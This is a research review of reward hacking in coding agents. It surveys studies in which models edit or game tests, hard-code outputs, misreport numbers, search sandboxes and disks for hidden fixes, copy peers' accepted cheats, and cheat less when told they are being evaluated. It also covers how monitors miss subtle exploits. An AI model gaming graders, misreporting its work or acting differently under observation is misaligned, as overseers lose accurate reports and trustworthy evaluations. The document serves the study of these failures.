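Models' answers about hypothetical shortcuts are also a poor measure of their tendency to cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* first asked five models about 200 dilemmas each, then gave them the impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas, but its cheating rate on the coding tasks was 86%. Across models and levels of pressure, the correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was only 0.30, which could easily have arisen by chance. The dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, so a model might reject the shortcuts it was asked about and still not consider a rewritten solution to be one. GPT-5.6 followed the instruction not to edit the test file, and cheated by changing its solution to satisfy the faulty test.

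## How far do current models show each regime?

Most tests of exploitation give a model a loophole and measure how often the model uses it. *Coding or Cheating?* removed the loophole and recorded whether coding agents looked for one anyway. Eight recent models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each attempted 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects three times, for a total of 480 runs. The agents had no network access, and their copies of the projects contained no trace of the real fixes.

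Nearly every model searched for the fix instead of working only from the code. In the mildest attempts, an agent looked for a later version in the project's history or on the internet. In more serious ones, it searched the version-control system's raw storage for changes that no branch pointed to. In the most serious, it searched the rest of the disk for newer code or hidden tests, or probed the sandbox's limits.

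The models differed widely. The two MiniMax models each made attempts on eight of nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 made none. These counts exclude one build-failure task, where the paper treats searching the installed packages as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a baseline, did nothing suspicious in 60 runs apart from that package search. If the runs were independent, no attempts in 60 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. The result also may not apply to other work, since the same model often cheated on the cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*.

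The published results mark a task if the model tried to cheat in any of its three runs. A model that tries in 20% of runs would be marked on 49% of tasks, so these results overstate how often a single run includes an attempt. The mildest attempts may not be cheating at all. An engineer with an old copy of Linux might well check whether someone has already fixed the bug, and the paper mentions no instruction not to.

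Attempts were more common on tasks that the paper classes as harder, but it measures difficulty by the spread of rewards across repeated runs, which doesn't reliably separate hard tasks from easy ones. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It equals 0.3 whether a model solves the task 10% or 90% of the time, and zero for a task that no model can solve. The paper's rewards use a wider scale, but the same problem applies. The two tasks that drew no attempts do look easy; one was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Still, the pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only 20 tasks and all were chosen for their high spread.

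### A learned shortcut or a model of the benchmark?

According to the paper, the searching is a shortcut learned from leaky training environments, "not a sign of intelligence". Two observations support this interpretation. Different models used similar sequences of commands, and they kept searching where searching could not succeed, as we would expect if training had once rewarded the habit.

In one published trace, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a Linux bug when it reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmark designers often copy a project as it stood before a fix, and that the copy might still contain the fix. It then searched the project's history, its raw storage, the network and the disk, moving on as each search failed. The model evidently represented how people build such tests and where they tend to make mistakes.

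This does not refute the author's view, because a policy can learn a shortcut through reinforcement and later come to represent why it works, as Beigi and colleagues' model did. DeepSeek's reasoning also covers only part of evaluator modelling, since it concerned where the answer might be and not which wrong answers the tests would accept. In another trace, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, checked for other branches and then worked out a solution from the code, without any reasoning about a benchmark.

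The study tested only finished models, so it cannot show that leaky training environments caused the habit. Running the same tasks on one model before and after reinforcement learning would test this directly.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, models can pass only by violating the specification. With one expected value changed in each task's tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming problems, or about three of the 103 in that set. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on software tasks from 33% to 38% and the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

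Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating on one version of the software tasks. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across four methods: editing tests, recognising a test's specific inputs, changing how the program compares values, and returning different results on repeated calls. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left other methods open.

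These exploits look adversarial in the looser sense, because the models could read both the specification and the test that contradicted it. But some models may change a correct program because they believe the test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave models feedback from incorrect tests, which the models could not edit. Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs to satisfy the feedback, sometimes by hard-coding the wrong answer. Adding wrong feedback to the training data made two 8-billion-parameter models more resistant to it.

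We can't tell from the cheating rate on impossible tasks alone whether a model is making a causal error or exploiting the grader, because both count as cheating. A model that trusts a faulty test is making a causal error, since passing tests usually accompanies correctness but doesn't cause it. If the model knows the test is faulty and satisfies it anyway, it is exploiting the grader.

### Do rates fall between generations?

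Reports of exploitation in released models were already common in 2025. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed. Developers now publish some exploitation rates of their own in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

An online summary titled *Reward Hacking* gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site AllThings.How gives figures for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reports how often two of its models acted beyond the target they were authorized to act on when a task was difficult or impossible. This behavior is broader than reward hacking, but its rate also measures whether a model will take a forbidden route to success. The last two rows of the table come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice,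 2026), which used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut.

| Test | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5%; Opus 4.7: 45% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20%; Opus 4.7: 12.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
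| Exceeding authorised scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| One honeypot task | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
| The same, described as a benchmark | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |

Most of these rates fell, but some of the drops could be due to chance if the tests were small. All of Anthropic's rates for impossible coding tasks are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with as few as 40 attempts per model. If there were 40, the difference between 45% and 37.5% would be three attempts, and the 95% confidence interval around 45% would run from 31% to 60%. The drop from 37.5% to 12.5% when the model was told not to cheat would be ten attempts, which is less likely to be chance. The clearest change in Anthropic's models may therefore be that they follow an instruction not to cheat, while their behaviour without one changed less.

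How much a rate of zero shows also depends on the number of trials. No failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and none in 200 with up to 1.5%. Two Stanford researchers criticized the GPT-6 Astra system card for omitting even the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

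Greater skill could explain some of the fall, since it reduces the need for shortcuts. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, and Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Results for a single model also vary greatly from test to test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in two studies that used impossible programming problems, but it cheated in about 30% of runs across a set of honeypots that peralice is developing with Goodhart Labs. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10%, with most of the cheating in two environments and a rate close to zero in almost every other. So a model that never cheats on one well-known type of test may still exploit graders on others.

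### Are the remaining exploits subtler?

In Fable 5.2's flagged runs, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its code, and that the real ones materially changed what the solution did. The model's account was so convincing that the grader at first seemed to be at fault. On a separate task with known flaws, the model tailored its solution to the evaluation data and moved work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that only its use of obvious shortcuts has fallen sharply. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

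Subtle exploits can become a larger share of the total without a model seeking them out. Suppose a model uses crude exploits in 30% of runs and subtle ones in 3%. If developers detect the crude ones and training removes nine tenths of them, subtle exploits go from 9% of the total to half, though they are no more common than before. Retargeting would require subtle exploits to become more common as the crude ones disappear.

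The effect of the extra line in the honeypot is more informative about what the model represents. With this line, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. A policy that optimised only for task score would not be expected to cheat less because it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2 apparently treated the line as information about what the evaluators were looking for, or as a hint to behave well. In either case, its behaviour under observation would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

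Anthropic found similar evidence in its own investigation for the Mythos 5.2 system card. Reviewers examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we cannot tell how far a low cheating rate in a test would hold outside it.

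### What agents learn from a colleague's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how exploits spread between agents whose weights stay fixed. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and used ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing the test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete properly.

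Most of the agents ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

In a later experiment, the effect of having an accepted cheat in the record varied by model. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without one and 86% with one, while gpt-5.6-terra cheated in 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking of the models may depend on the setting, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5.

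An accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and shows that the grader will accept it. It may also suggest that the rule against cheating does not really apply, or that the faulty test is correct. Vaid's variations help separate these kinds of information.

Telling agents how their work will be graded clearly increases cheating. When the only addition to the instructions was that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that addition, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. Agents could already run the visible tests, so they mainly learned from it that nothing else would decide acceptance. A policy that models its grader would use this information.

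Vaid favors the interpretation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that earlier acceptance made the approach legitimate. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, the probe scored 0.49 when the model was shown an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it was shown the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so the probe does not clearly show that the label mattered.

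Two other results are hard to explain by knowing exploitation alone. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%, and the share for gpt-5.6-luna fell from 95% to 81%. An agent that already knew the test was wrong would have learned little from the note, so some agents had probably trusted the test, though the note may also have suggested that someone would check. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Copying a method that the grader has just rejected looks more like imitation than an attempt to beat the grader.

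Whether cheating carried over to a new problem depended heavily on context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

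These experiments show that a model that rarely cheats when working alone may already be able to, and that a sentence about the grader can be enough to get it to cheat. A low rate of cheating alone is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know its grader's flaws. The experiments involved no training, so they do not show how optimisation produces exploits.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

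The less obvious regimes appear when researchers measure quality separately from the score a model can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run 1,779 visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A further 2,783 tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features as a real user might. The study covers about 2,000 runs, with models including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

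Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden scores differed widely. In the most dramatic failure, an agent wrote a C compiler that compiled nothing and just returned stored copies of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the exploit over the real compiler because the exploit had the higher visible score.

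Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not use columns from a join of two tables. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this failure deliberate. It is closest to causal Goodhart, since working features usually accompany a working system, but making each feature pass its own test does not make the system work.

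Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking gap" too broadly, for the whole difference between visible and hidden scores. Suppose an honest program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 95% of the tests that use one feature and 77% of those that combine five, a gap of 18 points without any exploitation. Some of the measured gap is therefore due to incomplete programs rather than reward hacking.

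The effect of capability supports this reading. Weaker models had larger gaps, whereas exploits that take skill should become more common as models improve. Larger projects also had larger gaps. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Showing agents tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points. Missing tests were the main problem on the database task, but on the compiler task the agent apparently could not build what the tests required.

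A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision had a narrower weakness. It had passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and it scored 97.8% on the visible tests in SpecBench and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it failed to reject, because the standard suite contained only valid ones. About half of the hidden tests came from that same suite, so the gap might have been larger on an entirely new set.

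### Is there still noise to select?

The best sign of regressional Goodhart in recent commercial models comes from an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. Agents had 100 steps to improve programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. They could see their score on a limited set of examples, but the true score used a larger, hidden set. The share of results that improved on the visible examples but not on the hidden set was 43% for Gemini 3 Pro, 56% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. The study used only ten problems with three trials of each, so the differences between models are unreliable.

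An agent that keeps its best-scoring program will tend to keep one that was lucky on the visible examples. This is regressional Goodhart, and it happens even if the agent knows nothing about how those examples differ from the rest. The agent may also tailor the program to the visible examples, which would be a different error. Under the noise model, selected programs should still improve on average, and the share of programs that failed to improve does not show whether the average fell.

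In the same study, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. Between 70% and 84% of results, depending on the agent's model, ran faster when tested alone but did not speed up the training of a complete model. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, but many may be real speedups of operations that take up little of the training time. If an operation takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1% faster, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

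Noise also affects the scores that developers publish. Fortune describes a known industry practice of re-running evaluations under different conditions to maximise the result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting the best of five overstates the average by about 1.2 points. The model does not change between runs, so the developer is selecting for noise.

### Why published rates favour flagrant exploits

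Researchers can often identify a flagrant exploit without measuring the overall quality of the output. For example, they can count a program as an exploit if it passes a test that contradicts the specification, however good the program is otherwise. They can detect a diffuse loss of quality only by comparing the grader's scores with a more accurate measure, which for open-ended answers is usually human judgement.

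Occasional falsification can take far fewer answers to detect than a slight decline in quality across all answers. Suppose one model falsifies a result in 2% of its answers, and another writes slightly worse answers throughout, so that people prefer its answers to the original model's 48% of the time instead of 50%. With a reliable detector, 150 answers give a 95% chance of catching the first model. Detecting the second model's decline with 80% power takes about 4,900 human comparisons.

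Benchmarks add to the imbalance, because a honeypot can reveal only the kind of exploit its designers had in mind. System cards may add to it too. Mowshowitz's guide to the Mythos 5.2 card, which concentrates on what is new, has headings for reward hacking during training, impossible tasks and awareness of graders, but not for overoptimisation of reward models. SpecBench counted deliberate exploits and ordinary failures in the same programs, and the ordinary failures were much more common. A reader of honeypot results and system cards could easily conclude instead that adversarial exploitation is the usual way current models go wrong.

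Subtle exploits are also hard to count, so the bias does not always favour exploits. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor transcripts of successful cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89% of cases on short programming problems but only 42 to 65% on larger software tasks. If two models cheat equally often but monitors catch the second half as often as the first, a study that relies on those monitors will report half as much cheating for the second.
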